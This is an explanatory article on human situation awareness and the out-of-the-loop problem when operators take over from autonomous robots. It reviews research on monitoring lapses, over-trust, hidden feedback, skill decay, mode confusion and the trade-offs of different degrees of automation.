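# Operator Situation Awareness and the Out-of-the-Loop Problem When Retaking Control of a Robot

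## What does an operator need to know before taking control of a robot?

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is present in a changing situation, what it means, and what will happen next. It matters in robotics because a robot can run alone for long stretches and then need a person. A takeover is the moment the person assumes control, while a handover is the whole transfer in either direction, including the request, preparation and confirmation. People who have been supervising automation tend to notice problems later and take over less well than people who were doing the work themselves. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Much of their evidence and most of the vocabulary come from aviation in the 1980s and 1990s.

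In a hypothetical incident, a robot arm servicing an equipment bay that people cannot easily reach has worked alone for twenty minutes when it stops, goes into a safe hold (it stays still and waits) and asks for help on the operator's screen. The equipment itself existed. *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control* (Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, 1999) described an arm with six degrees of freedom and a mock experiment bay called the TaskBoard. The arm had to undo two bolts, lift off a hard cover, swap a battery, tighten two more bolts and hold up crystals for a human expert to inspect. To remove the battery, it located the handle by camera, lowered the gripper and closed the jaws until contact switches touched. The software then checked the grasp by comparing the width of the jaws with the width of the handle. If they did not match, it reported an error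 and the arm tried again.

Suppose the tries have run out. Before touching the controls, the operator has to find out five things:

- What physical state the arm is in: where each joint is, whether the jaws are open, and whether the battery sits in its slot or hangs half out of it.
- What the arm has finished. The cover should be off by now, but a step that the software lists as complete may still have gone wrong.
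- Why it stopped. A handle that has shifted, a jammed battery and a bad camera reading could all give the same error, and each needs a different remedy.
- Which functions the software will go on performing once the operator has the controls.
- What will happen next, both while the operator waits and after the operator gives control back.

A screen can show some of this information. The TaskBoard's checklist showed whether each step was pending, executing, successful or failed. It also gave the step's start time and duration, the person or robot responsible, and the predicted and actual values of whatever the step should have changed. But one reason Kortenkamp and colleagues gave for a takeover is that the arm may have moved to the wrong place without the software registering the error. In that case the checklist is wrong too, and the operator has to look at the arm itself.

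Schreckenghost (1999), in *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, worked with the same family of software and distinguished two jobs that an operator's display has to support. The operator needs to follow the system in real time, and also to review what it did while unsupervised, including the commands and conditions that led up to a fault. The operator of the stopped arm begins with the second job and has to finish it within the time budget, which is the time between the call for help and the deadline for a correct action.

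### Perceiving, understanding, predicting

The usual definition of situation awareness is Mica Endsley's, from 1988. Endsley described its three levels in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society in February 2000. Perception is noticing the relevant elements of the situation. The operator sees that the jaws are closed and reads the width of the gap between them. Comprehension is understanding what those elements mean. If the gap is narrower than the handle, the jaws have probably closed on nothing, so the battery is probably still in its slot. Projection is anticipating what comes next. If the software tries again from the same camera reading, it will probably miss again.

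An operator can fail at any of these levels, and may draw the wrong conclusion even after reading every number correctly. In Endsley's account, a person's goals and mental model (the internal picture of how the system works) also direct what the person looks at, so attention does not simply move from the first level to the third. An operator who already suspects a jammed battery will look for signs of a jam and may never check the camera, so the first guess at a takeover strongly affects what the operator notices.

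Endsley divided the out-of-the-loop problem into two difficulties, detecting that the system has failed and understanding its state. The arm in the example has stopped, so the operator already knows it has failed. The operator still has to understand the arm's state, which is harder after twenty minutes of autonomy because awareness of system state "cannot be sustained passively", according to a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

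Endsley's definition doesn't specify which elements matter, and her lists for pilots range from fuel and flight modes to terrain and icing. Jill Drury, Jean Scholtz and Holly Yanco gave a shorter list for robots in *Awareness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). For one person and one robot, they defined the person's awareness as an understanding of the robot's location, activities, status and surroundings, along with how certain the person is of each. Certainty matters here because joint sensors may report the arm's position precisely, while the battery's position may come only from an old camera image. They also defined the robot's awareness as its knowledge of the person's commands and of any constraints on obeying them. Their list identifies what the operator needs to know about, and Endsley's levels describe how far that knowledge has to go. The operator of the stopped arm needs both,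 because "status" covers the fact that the arm has stopped but not the reason or the likely consequence.

Researchers often measure what an operator knows with Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a freeze-probe method. While a participant works on a simulated task, the experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks questions that cover all three levels. The experimenter then scores the answers against the state of the simulation at the freeze. For the arm, "What is the gripper holding?" could test perception, and "If you returned control now, which step would the arm carry out first?" could test projection. The score reflects what participants know, which can differ considerably from how well informed they feel, though researchers disagree about how much the interruption and the reliance on memory distort the score.

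### What keeps running after a takeover

The fourth item on the operator's list, which functions the software still performs, depends on how engineers have organised that software. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes a design that had by then become the de facto standard for autonomous robots, after at least three research groups arrived at it more or less independently around 1990. Earlier robots sensed, planned and then executed the plan, so an unexpected result at one step could leave the robot carrying out the following steps in the wrong circumstances. Gat called this "running researcher syndrome" because researchers had to chase the robot to reach its stop button.

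The newer design has three layers. The bottom layer, reactive control, uses short feedback loops that tie sensors directly to motors, for example to move to a destination while avoiding collisions. Each pass through a loop must take a short, bounded time. On the TaskBoard, dozens of these routines, which the builders called skills, could run hundreds of times a second. The middle layer, task sequencing, selects which skills to activate and with what settings, and responds when a step doesn't go as the programmer intended. The top layer, planning, computes a course of action toward a goal, and may take so long that the robot changes behaviour several times before the plan is ready.

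Gat justified having three layers by what each has to remember. Reactive control keeps almost no memory, sequencing remembers the past, and planning holds predictions about the future. A person taking over can use this division as a rough guide, looking for joint positions in the reactive layer, finished steps in the sequencing layer, and upcoming steps in the planning layer. "Taking control" is ambiguous because the layers run as separate processes, so interrupting one does not necessarily interrupt the others.

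A person can step in at any of them. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues (1997), in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, mapped the possibilities:

- At the planning layer, the person gives the robot goals, much as one would give them to a human teammate.
- At the sequencing layer, the person supervises, and can rearrange the robot's tasks or stop it.
- At the reactive layer, the person guides the movement while functions such as obstacle avoidance or grasping go on working.
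- In teleoperation, meaning direct remote control of the robot's movements, the person's commands go straight to the motors and bypass all three layers.

Working systems often stop short of that last entry, which is the purest case. When a TaskBoard operator clicked "Level of Autonomy" and then "manual", the sequencing layer safely stopped its current action and activated the skills for teleoperation. The operator could move a wireframe model of the arm on the screen, then send the chosen position to the real arm. The software still blocked any movement past a joint limit, and an operator who had forgotten this could easily mistake a blocked command for a broken arm.

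In the 1997 paper's simulated space station, more of the software stayed active during teleoperation. The sequencing layer still chose the next skill and monitored whether the operator had carried it out. In one example, a task requires the left arm to grasp a light, but the operator commands the right arm, which picks up a fire extinguisher. The sequencing layer keeps waiting for a left-arm grasp. The operator notices the mistake and grasps the light with the left arm, and the task continues with the extinguisher still in the robot's right hand. The programmers had anticipated this kind of mistake and added a visual check of the other arm, which updated the software's record. Without such a check, the robot would have resumed work with a false record of its own state.

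The same system displayed the list of tasks and the changes to the software's memory during teleoperation, but during autonomous work it hid both unless the operator asked for them. This is a sensible way to keep the screen uncluttered. However, an operator who takes over after twenty minutes of autonomous work may have seen none of the history they now need.

Engineers often deliberately leave some automated functions running when an operator takes manual control. In the control software Schreckenghost described for a crew's air supply, the monitoring programs kept running in manual mode and issued cautions and warnings to the person doing the work. But these papers report designs and demonstrations, not measurements of whether operators could say which functions were still active at a given moment.

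### Modes and surprises

A mode is a setting that determines how the robot responds to commands and which functions it performs itself. On the TaskBoard, filter routines interpreted desired joint positions differently depending on the mode, so an operator had to know the mode to predict what a command would do.

Mode confusion arises when the operator believes the robot is in one mode and it is in another. The space-station software could plausibly have caused this. In semi-autonomous mode, it asked before each elementary action whether the person or the robot should perform it. One possible reply, "robot takes over", switched the robot to full autonomy and ended the questions. An operator who thought this reply approved only the next action would then see the arm carry on with the rest of the task.

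Mode confusion has had fatal consequences in aviation. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) describes the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. The crew intended to descend at 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. The display read "3.3", but the aircraft was probably in a different descent mode from the one the pilots had in mind, where that meant 3,300 feet per minute.

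Bredereke and Lankenau, who also applied their analysis to a robotic wheelchair, define mode confusion as a mismatch between a machine's behaviour and the user's mental model of it. Their small example shows why people can be slow to notice. A machine has four modes, but the user's mental model has only three. If the user gives input *a* four times, the machine produces x, y, z, x, as the user expects. After *a*, *b*, *a*, *a*, the user again expects x, y, z, x, but the machine produces x, y, z, z. The machine and the mental model diverged at the second input, but the user could not see anything wrong until the fourth.

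That visible moment is an automation surprise, which occurs when the machine does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator did expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports from airline pilots, whose typical questions included "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Mode confusion was one of several sources of these surprises. Crews usually discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's movement rather than their displays, and by then they might have too little room to recover. Woods and Sarter found that the potential for surprise was greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about the automation is weak. Their evidence concerns aircraft, but a robot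 that has worked alone for twenty minutes is also acting without an immediately preceding command.

### Who does which part of the work

A level of automation describes how person and machine divide the work, whereas layers describe how engineers organise a robot's software. Endsley and the engineer David Kaber split that work into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. For the stuck battery, the options might be to scan for the handle again, approach it from another angle, or leave the battery for a person. Their scheme has ten levels, six of which appear here as Endsley listed them.

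| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

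The operator and the robot share monitoring at every level of automation except the first and the last. An operator supervising an almost fully automatic robot therefore still does some of the monitoring, even though the robot carries out nearly all of the task.

The TaskBoard operator who chose "manual" got roughly what the scheme calls action support or batch processing, one or two levels above manual control in Endsley's table. The operator generated the options and selected one, but the software drove the arm to the position the operator sent and enforced the joint limits on the way.

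## How does a period of autonomy weaken the operator's understanding?

The operator of the stopped arm may be unable to say why it stopped, despite having had twenty minutes to follow its work. Researchers have proposed five explanations. The operator's attention may have lapsed. The operator may have trusted the arm too much to check on it. The automation may have hidden information that a person doing the job by hand would have had. The operator's own skill may have faded from lack of use. Or people may understand a task less well when they watch it, however closely, than when they make the decisions themselves.

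These causes often act together and are hard to tell apart after an accident, but they call for different remedies. An alarm can make up for a lapse of attention, but it won't help an operator who has forgotten how to drive the arm. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) listed missed changes, over-trust, loss of awareness and decay of manual skill as separate consequences of removing a person from direct control. Endsley later grouped all of these except skill decay under loss of situation awareness. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also separated awareness from skill, and used the term "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" for the two together.

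The word "loop" has two meanings here. In a control loop, a controller uses a sensor reading to move a motor, and the movement changes the next reading. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" is kept informed. *Humanwashing* (2026), which examines the history of the metaphor, points out that Endsley and Kiris were writing mainly about the flow of information in their much-cited 1995 experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem. An operator who lets the arm work alone has left the control loop but can stay in the information loop by reading the screen. Much of the debate about causes is over whether reading the screen is enough to maintain the operator's understanding.

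### Lapses of attention

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate. The operator then mostly watches the automation and steps in when it fails.

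Bainbridge thought nobody could do the monitoring well. Citing vigilance studies that Mackworth published in 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Plants had tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can copy down a reading without taking it in.

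If lapses of attention are the main cause, operators should take longer to notice trouble the longer an uneventful watch lasts, and an alarm should remove most of the delay. This explanation doesn't fit the stopped arm very well, because twenty minutes is within Bainbridge's limit and the arm raised its own alarm. A lapse could still explain why the operator doesn't know what happened earlier. If a bolt came out crooked in the ninth minute and the screen showed it only briefly, the operator may have missed it.

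Monitoring is also harder than it looks. Kaber and Endsley noted that a monitor has less to control than a manual operator but often too many components to keep track of, and in a 2000 talk Endsley cited research in which people rated their workload as high while monitoring. An operator can therefore miss something through overload as well as boredom. Adding readings to a display just for completeness could make the overload worse.

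### Too much trust

Over-trust, which many researchers call complacency, also leads operators to miss signals. The operator is alert but has concluded, often from good evidence, that checking isn't worth the effort. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, classed over-reliance as "misuse" of automation and warned that it can produce monitoring failures and biased decisions. The factors they thought affected monitoring included the operator's workload and the automation's reliability and consistency.

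Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed on take-off at Detroit in 1987. The crew had not correctly set the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. A warning system should have alerted them, but it failed, and they had not checked for themselves. Kaber and Endsley blamed the crew's reliance on the warning system. That is plausible, but a single accident cannot show whether the crew would have checked without one.

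Over-trust depends on the automation's record, so its effects should differ from those of an attention lapse. If two operators watch the arm for the same twenty minutes, but one saw it drop a battery last week and the other has only seen it succeed, the first should check more often and notice trouble sooner. Performance should be worst at the first failure after a long run of successes. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) calls this the "first automation failure effect". The same paper cites work by Merlo, Wickens and Yeh in which people who had experienced imperfect automation adjusted their trust and could even perform better once they had adapted to it.

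Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to respond by making the arm fail now and then on purpose, because the operator would stop trusting the machine. As an example of how distrust can hurt performance, she cited a study by Ephrath in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes a general "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of what is happening, and less likely to be able to take over, as designers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable and robust. Over-trust would produce this pattern, but other causes would too, since reliable automation also gives operators fewer decisions to make and fewer chances to practise.

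### Hidden information

Even an attentive and sceptical operator can miss a failure if the automation hides its signs. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for its effects, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. Kaber and Endsley described a case from the 1980s, when an engine gradually failed on a Boeing 747 over the Pacific. The pilot didn't know because the autopilot was compensating for the failure. When it stopped compensating, the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

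A fault in a robot arm could go unnoticed in the same way. If a joint begins to stick, the reactive layer can apply more force to keep the gripper on its path, so the screen shows the arm where it should be. The operator discovers the problem only after taking over, when the arm responds badly to commands. An unannounced mode change can also leave the operator unaware of what the next command will do.

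Dekker and Woods describe some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong". Citing this phrase, Barshi argues that designers cannot eliminate every possible error, so they should at least make sure strong automation isn't silent. Otherwise the person has no way of knowing when to step in. Bainbridge had similarly wanted automation to fail obviously. Engineers of her time saw "graceful degradation", the gradual decline of human performance, as an advantage people had over machines. She advised against building it into automation, because a gradual decline is hard for someone monitoring the system to spot. She also wanted the automation itself to check for unusual movement in the variables it controlled. For the sticking joint, that would mean reporting the extra force as well as the position.

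Designers also remove feedback on purpose. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, distinguishes intentional from unintentional changes in the information an operator receives. The programmers of the simulated space station intentionally hid the task list during autonomous work. The sticking joint would have been hidden unintentionally, so there is probably no button to reveal it.

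If missing feedback is the cause, operators should do badly even when they are alert, and restoring the information should fix most of the problem. This explanation is therefore the easiest of the five to act on, provided the designer can predict which information the automation will leave out.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's argument about skill starts from several studies that compared experienced and inexperienced process operators. When experienced operators move a plant's output to a new level, they make very few adjustments, and the output reaches the target smoothly and quickly. With inexperienced operators, it swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. A former expert who has been monitoring may therefore control the plant like a beginner after taking over.

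Lack of practice harms understanding as well as control. A practised operator knows roughly what should follow a movement, but one who is out of practice has to act, wait and look at the result. If the result is wrong, the operator may not be able to tell whether the machine has a fault or the command was poor. If the gripper overshoots the battery handle during teleoperation, for example, a joint may be slipping, or the operator may have forgotten how sharply the arm responds. Correcting the overshoot then adds work at a bad moment.

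Bainbridge similarly argued that people retrieve knowledge more efficiently when they use it often, and that they develop working knowledge of a process only by applying what they know and seeing whether it was right. Operators who learn the theory in a classroom, without suitable practice, probably won't understand or remember much of it. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

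Two of Bainbridge's ironies follow from this. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work, so they need more skill than average despite having had little practice. And the most successful automation, which rarely requires manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was not possible. She knew of one plant where operators, apparently because they valued the practice, switched the process to manual on the night shift when management was absent.

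Bainbridge argued all this from general knowledge about skill. The studies she cited compared experienced with inexperienced operators, and she gave no measurements of how much skill experienced operators lost during a period of automation. Skill fades gradually with disuse, so her argument can explain little of what the arm's operator lost in the last twenty minutes. It does imply that an operator who drove the arm yesterday will take over better than one who last drove it a year ago, even if both have just watched the same run.

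### Watching instead of deciding

Kaber and Endsley used the term "passive information processor" for someone who watches what a computer or another person does and accepts or rejects it. This person may look at the same displays as someone doing the job, but doesn't plan the work, choose between options or carry anything out.

Bainbridge's account of working memory suggests why that matters even when the information is the same. While controlling a process, experienced operators mostly keep in mind the results of their own predictions and decisions about it, rather than the raw readings. This picture takes time to build, and she noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who chose to move the arm toward the battery from the left because the cover was in the way would remember where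 the cover was, while someone who only watched the arm approach from that side might never have asked why it did.

Accepting or rejecting a computer's decisions is also difficult to do well. Bainbridge pointed out that a computer can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, so the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She concluded that if an operator must follow the computer's reasoning, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even where that is less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the point of disagreement.

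On this account, operators should be able to report the facts in front of them but have more trouble interpreting those facts and predicting what will happen next. An alarm should not help much, while leaving operators some of the decisions should help more.

Endsley and Kiris tested the idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. The experiment compared five levels of control. At the first level, people made the decisions alone. At the second, the expert system offered recommendations. At the third, it chose an option but needed the person's agreement to act. At the fourth, it acted on its choice unless the person vetoed it. At the fifth, it decided and acted without the person.

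When the expert system failed, people who had been using it took longer to make decisions than people who had worked manually, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. These problems were greatest under full automation and considerably smaller at intermediate levels, where people kept more control. The automation mainly reduced comprehension. People who had used the system took in the basic facts about as well as manual operators did, but were worse at saying what those facts meant for the task.

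That pattern led Endsley and Kiris to conclude that a shift from active to passive processing was "most likely" responsible. People who had stopped paying attention, or had trusted the expert system too much to look, should have missed the facts as well. A single experimental session also leaves little time for a skill to decay. The caution in "most likely" is appropriate because Endsley and Kiris reached their conclusion by ruling out alternatives, without observing people processing information passively. A mildly complacent person might glance at every reading and remember it without thinking about it, and the scores would look much the same.

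Their task also required people only to make choices, not to retake physical control of anything, so the experiment does not show whether the same delay occurs when a person takes over a machine that is in an awkward position.

### Ten students and a simulated arm

Kaber, Onal and Endsley studied the problem in robotics in *Design of Automation for Telerobots* (2000). Ten students worked with a simulated robot arm that handled containers of plutonium. The experimenters compared five levels of automation, including batch processing, supervisory control and full automation. The automation failed twice in every trial. Each time, a message announced the failure and the participant had to continue by teleoperation. The experimenters measured speed and collisions during normal operation, how long participants took to recover from each failure, and their situation awareness and workload.

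The recovery times matter most for a takeover. Participants recovered more slowly after full automation than after either batch processing or supervisory control. The paper plots the means without printing their values, so it is hard to tell how large the difference was. One sentence in the paper also reverses the result by using "shorter" where the discussion makes clear that "longer" is meant.

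In the arm task, projection differed significantly with the level of automation, but the other two levels of situation awareness, perception and comprehension, did not. Endsley and Kiris likewise found that the losses lie beyond simply noticing things, but in their navigation task comprehension suffered. The tasks may explain this difference, since somebody moving an arm among containers has to anticipate where it will go next. With ten participants in the arm experiment, the discrepancy could equally be due to chance. An experiment that small can easily miss a real effect, so the nonsignificant result for comprehension is weak evidence that comprehension was unaffected.

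In Endsley and Kaber's scheme, supervisory control differs from full automation only in that the person still shares the monitoring. If only decision-making mattered, the two should have produced similar recovery times in the experiment. Monitoring may protect people more than the passive-processing account implies, or supervisors may not be entirely passive. Kaber and Endsley noted that supervisory control, unlike pure monitoring, can include choosing a plan for dealing with an error and shifting control between person and computer.

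The levels of automation ranked differently in another task. Kaber and Endsley had thirty students use all ten levels to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. In the trials that tested failures, the students had to take control three times, at random moments, for a minute each time. Endsley reported that people recovered most slowly when the automation had let them queue tasks in advance, and said they were most out of the loop in that condition. Yet batch processing, which also leaves the decisions to the person, was one of the better conditions for the simulated arm.

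These results are compatible if recovery depends on how far the operator's attention has drifted from the task when a failure occurs. Someone who has lined up several boxes has made every decision, but made them a while ago, and can stop thinking until the queue runs out. The official level of automation would then be only a rough guide to how involved the operator is. Researchers dispute whether meta-analyses show that recovery still tends to worsen as automation increases.

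The arm experiment is also limited because a message announced each failure, so nobody had to detect one. It therefore did not test whether lapses of attention or over-trust would have led participants to miss a failure, and a silent fault could well have produced much longer delays. The results apply to a robot that stops and signals for help, like the arm in the equipment bay. Even with the failure announced, people who had taken no part in the work took longer to resume it.

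### What rover users failed to understand

The most direct evidence about what people stop understanding as a robot becomes more autonomous comes from a field study, *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (2007). Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen observed scientists remotely using a rover in Chile's Atacama Desert and looked for breakdowns in common ground, the shared knowledge that lets two parties work together without explaining everything.

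The breakdowns changed as the rover became more autonomous. At low autonomy, they occurred mostly because the scientists directing the rover couldn't see enough of its surroundings or circumstances to interpret what it sent back. At higher autonomy, the scientists could see what the rover had done but increasingly couldn't work out why.

Passive processing would explain the change well. While the scientists were specifying the rover's actions, they did not have to reconstruct the reasons for them. But missing feedback explains the change about as well, because the rover's software could have recorded and sent the reasons for its choices. A field study cannot separate the two explanations because it cannot hold everything else constant. The scientists were also interpreting data and planning work, not taking control of a robot in trouble, and they did not face the same kind of time limits.

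Even so, the study is relevant to what information an operator should receive before a takeover. More camera images would have helped the scientists who lacked context, but would have done little for someone who already had a clear picture of the rover in the wrong place and wanted to know why it had gone there.

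## How much can be automated before people can no longer take over well?

In the experiment with the simulated arm and the plutonium containers, people recovered more slowly after full automation than after partial automation. Human-factors researchers call the general version of this result the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation improves routine work but makes performance worse when the automation fails. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, added that performance suffers most at the first failure.

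A more specific version is that takeovers get sharply worse at one point, when the automation goes from informing the operator to choosing and carrying out actions. This version matters more to designers because, if it is right, they can give operators a lot of help with seeing and diagnosing before takeovers suffer much.

### What counts as more automation

Research on the lumberjack effect mostly uses Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's (2000) scheme rather than Endsley and Kaber's ten levels. It divides automation into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At each stage the automation can do more or less of the work. Sebok, Wickens and Gacy (2011), in *Automation for Human-Robotic Interaction*, worked out what this means for a robot arm on a space station.

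| Stage | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Shows all the raw data | Highlights the camera view likely to be most useful |
| Interpreting it | Gives no help | Diagnoses which control axis has moved too far |
| Choosing | Suggests a set of camera views to pick from | Assigns the three best views, which the operator can override |
| Carrying out | Leaves the operator to control each joint | Drives the arm to a point the operator has picked |

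Researchers combine stage and level into a single "degree of automation". A system has a higher degree if it does more at the same stage, or if it reaches a later stage. This ranks systems without showing how far apart they are, and some pairs can't be ranked at all, such as a very thorough diagnostic aid and a weak autopilot.

### The meta-analysis

The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. They pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, ranked them again by how people did, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Conditions that did not differ significantly got tied ranks. This measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, is +1 if the outcome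 rises with every increase in automation and −1 if it falls with every increase.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages have the signs that the lumberjack effect predicts. Routine performance improved and people felt their workload was lower, but they were less aware of the situation and did worse when they had to resume the task by hand. The method uses ranks, so it measures how consistently these changes occurred but not their size, and a tau of −0.34 could correspond to two extra seconds or twenty.

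The evidence for the costs is also weaker than the evidence for the benefit. Onnasch's team used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The effect on manual performance was significant and the effect on awareness barely so, but neither would have been significant in a two-sided test at the usual 5% threshold. The team also defined awareness broadly, including both direct measures such as SAGAT and mistakes from which they inferred poor awareness, such as following bad advice from the automation.

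The evidence for a sharp decline in manual performance after a failure comes from a smaller analysis of the six experiments that compared automation on either side of the boundary between interpreting and choosing. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure, close to the worst possible value. Onnasch's team explained this by the generation effect, the finding that people remember things better when they produce them themselves.

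But only two of those six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both, so in 2014 the direct evidence that crossing the boundary made recovery worse came from a single research group. The team's main advice to designers was to keep people somewhat involved in choosing and carrying out actions when manual recovery matters.

Onnasch's team also concluded that no degree of automation is clearly best. Each increase seemed to add some risk, so they doubted the popular advice that medium automation gives most of the benefit with none of the drawbacks.

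### A robot arm and a spacecraft's air supply

Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested the claim on a simulated robot arm of the kind astronauts use. The 36 participants had to move the arm past an obstacle to a target while watching three camera views. One group steered by hand. A second group also steered by hand, but with an orange line on the screen that showed the recommended path and how far the arm had strayed from it. For a third group, an autopilot steered the arm along the line.

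Participants practised for several hours with automation that never failed, then did seven trials. In the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the orange line led into a table and the autopilot followed it. The people steering by hand received the same wrong coordinates. The warning that normally sounded near a hazard also failed. The experimenters counted how often the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone.

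People were faster and more accurate with the line than without it when the coordinates were good, and they did better still with the autopilot. The autopilot group did much worse when the coordinates were bad. Wickens described the performance loss with the line in the failure trial as "minimal". Li and colleagues therefore recommended a medium stage of automation for this job.

This fits the lumberjack effect well, including the sharp rise once the machine takes over the steering. It also suggests that the curve can be nearly flat before that point, which is more encouraging than the meta-analysis. A designer could add the orange line with very little loss in how well people take over.

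The reason for the bad result is less clear. With the autopilot on, participants could still see the arm heading for the table, and they only had to stop it. Wickens thought they had become complacent and looked less often at the views that would have shown the problem. A computer model built on that idea predicted the results closely, but it had only three conditions to predict. If he is right, the autopilot group mainly failed to notice the problem, so the experiment is better evidence about detection than about driving the arm afterwards. That would make it less relevant to an arm that detects the problem itself, stops and calls for help.

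Lorenz and colleagues (2002), in *Automated Fault-Management in a Simulated Spaceflight Micro-World*, got a different pattern from a system that controlled a spacecraft's atmosphere. An expert system helped participants deal with faults at one of three levels:

- At the low level it gave them a computerised guide to finding the fault.
- At the medium level it diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.
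- At the high level it diagnosed the fault and carried out the repair itself, unless the participant vetoed it.

In a tenth of the trials, the expert system failed completely and participants had to find the fault on their own. When it worked, participants diagnosed faults more accurately, identified them faster and had a lower workload, as the lumberjack effect predicts. When it failed, they took longer to identify faults, but the delay was greater at the medium level than at the high level.

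The records of what participants had looked at suggest a reason. At the high level, they didn't have to carry out repairs while the expert system was working and used the time to examine the fault, whereas at the medium level they were busy following the recommended repair. This result counts against the rule that more automation always means a worse recovery, but it's compatible with a boundary between interpreting and choosing, because both the medium and the high level were past it.

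The meta-analysis counted this experiment as mild support for the lumberjack effect, with a tau of −0.33 for manual performance, which is the value given by ranking the low level best, the high level second and the medium level worst. The experiment therefore moved the average toward the trend, even though its most interesting result contradicts that trend.

How people use the time that automation frees seems to matter a good deal. Participants in the atmosphere experiment spent it checking the system, perhaps partly because they had to approve each repair. Drivers often turn to other tasks. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, reported that drivers who did so had worse situation awareness than manual drivers, whether they used adaptive cruise control or highly automated driving. Some studies of partly automated driving found a marked increase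 in glances away from the road, but *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier findings as mixed.

How well the operator of the arm in the equipment bay takes over therefore depends only partly on the degree of automation. An operator who spends the twenty minutes looking through the gripper camera may well take over better than one who spends them approving each step of a checklist, but one who spends them answering email probably won't.

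### Does the trade-off appear in complex work?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, and most of the tasks were much simpler than those in real control rooms. Onnasch's team found no sign that expertise changed the result, but only three experiments used experts, so the team could easily have missed a difference.

In 2018, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so experiments on the first can't reliably predict performance in the second. They then tested for the trade-off by having licensed crews carry out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload did not fall as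 expected, and the crews handled failures about equally well at every degree of automation.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important of their five objections is that the automation kept working in the "failure" trials. It was a computerised system that helped crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, and the failure was a valve in the plant that did not close. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself. A working aid may well help people deal with a broken valve, and a more capable aid may help them more.

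Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of awareness, in which crews judged how important various plant readings were in the current situation. They pointed out that these judgments partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. An experienced operator can know that the state of a valve is important without knowing whether the valve is open. With SAGAT, crews would have had to report the current state.

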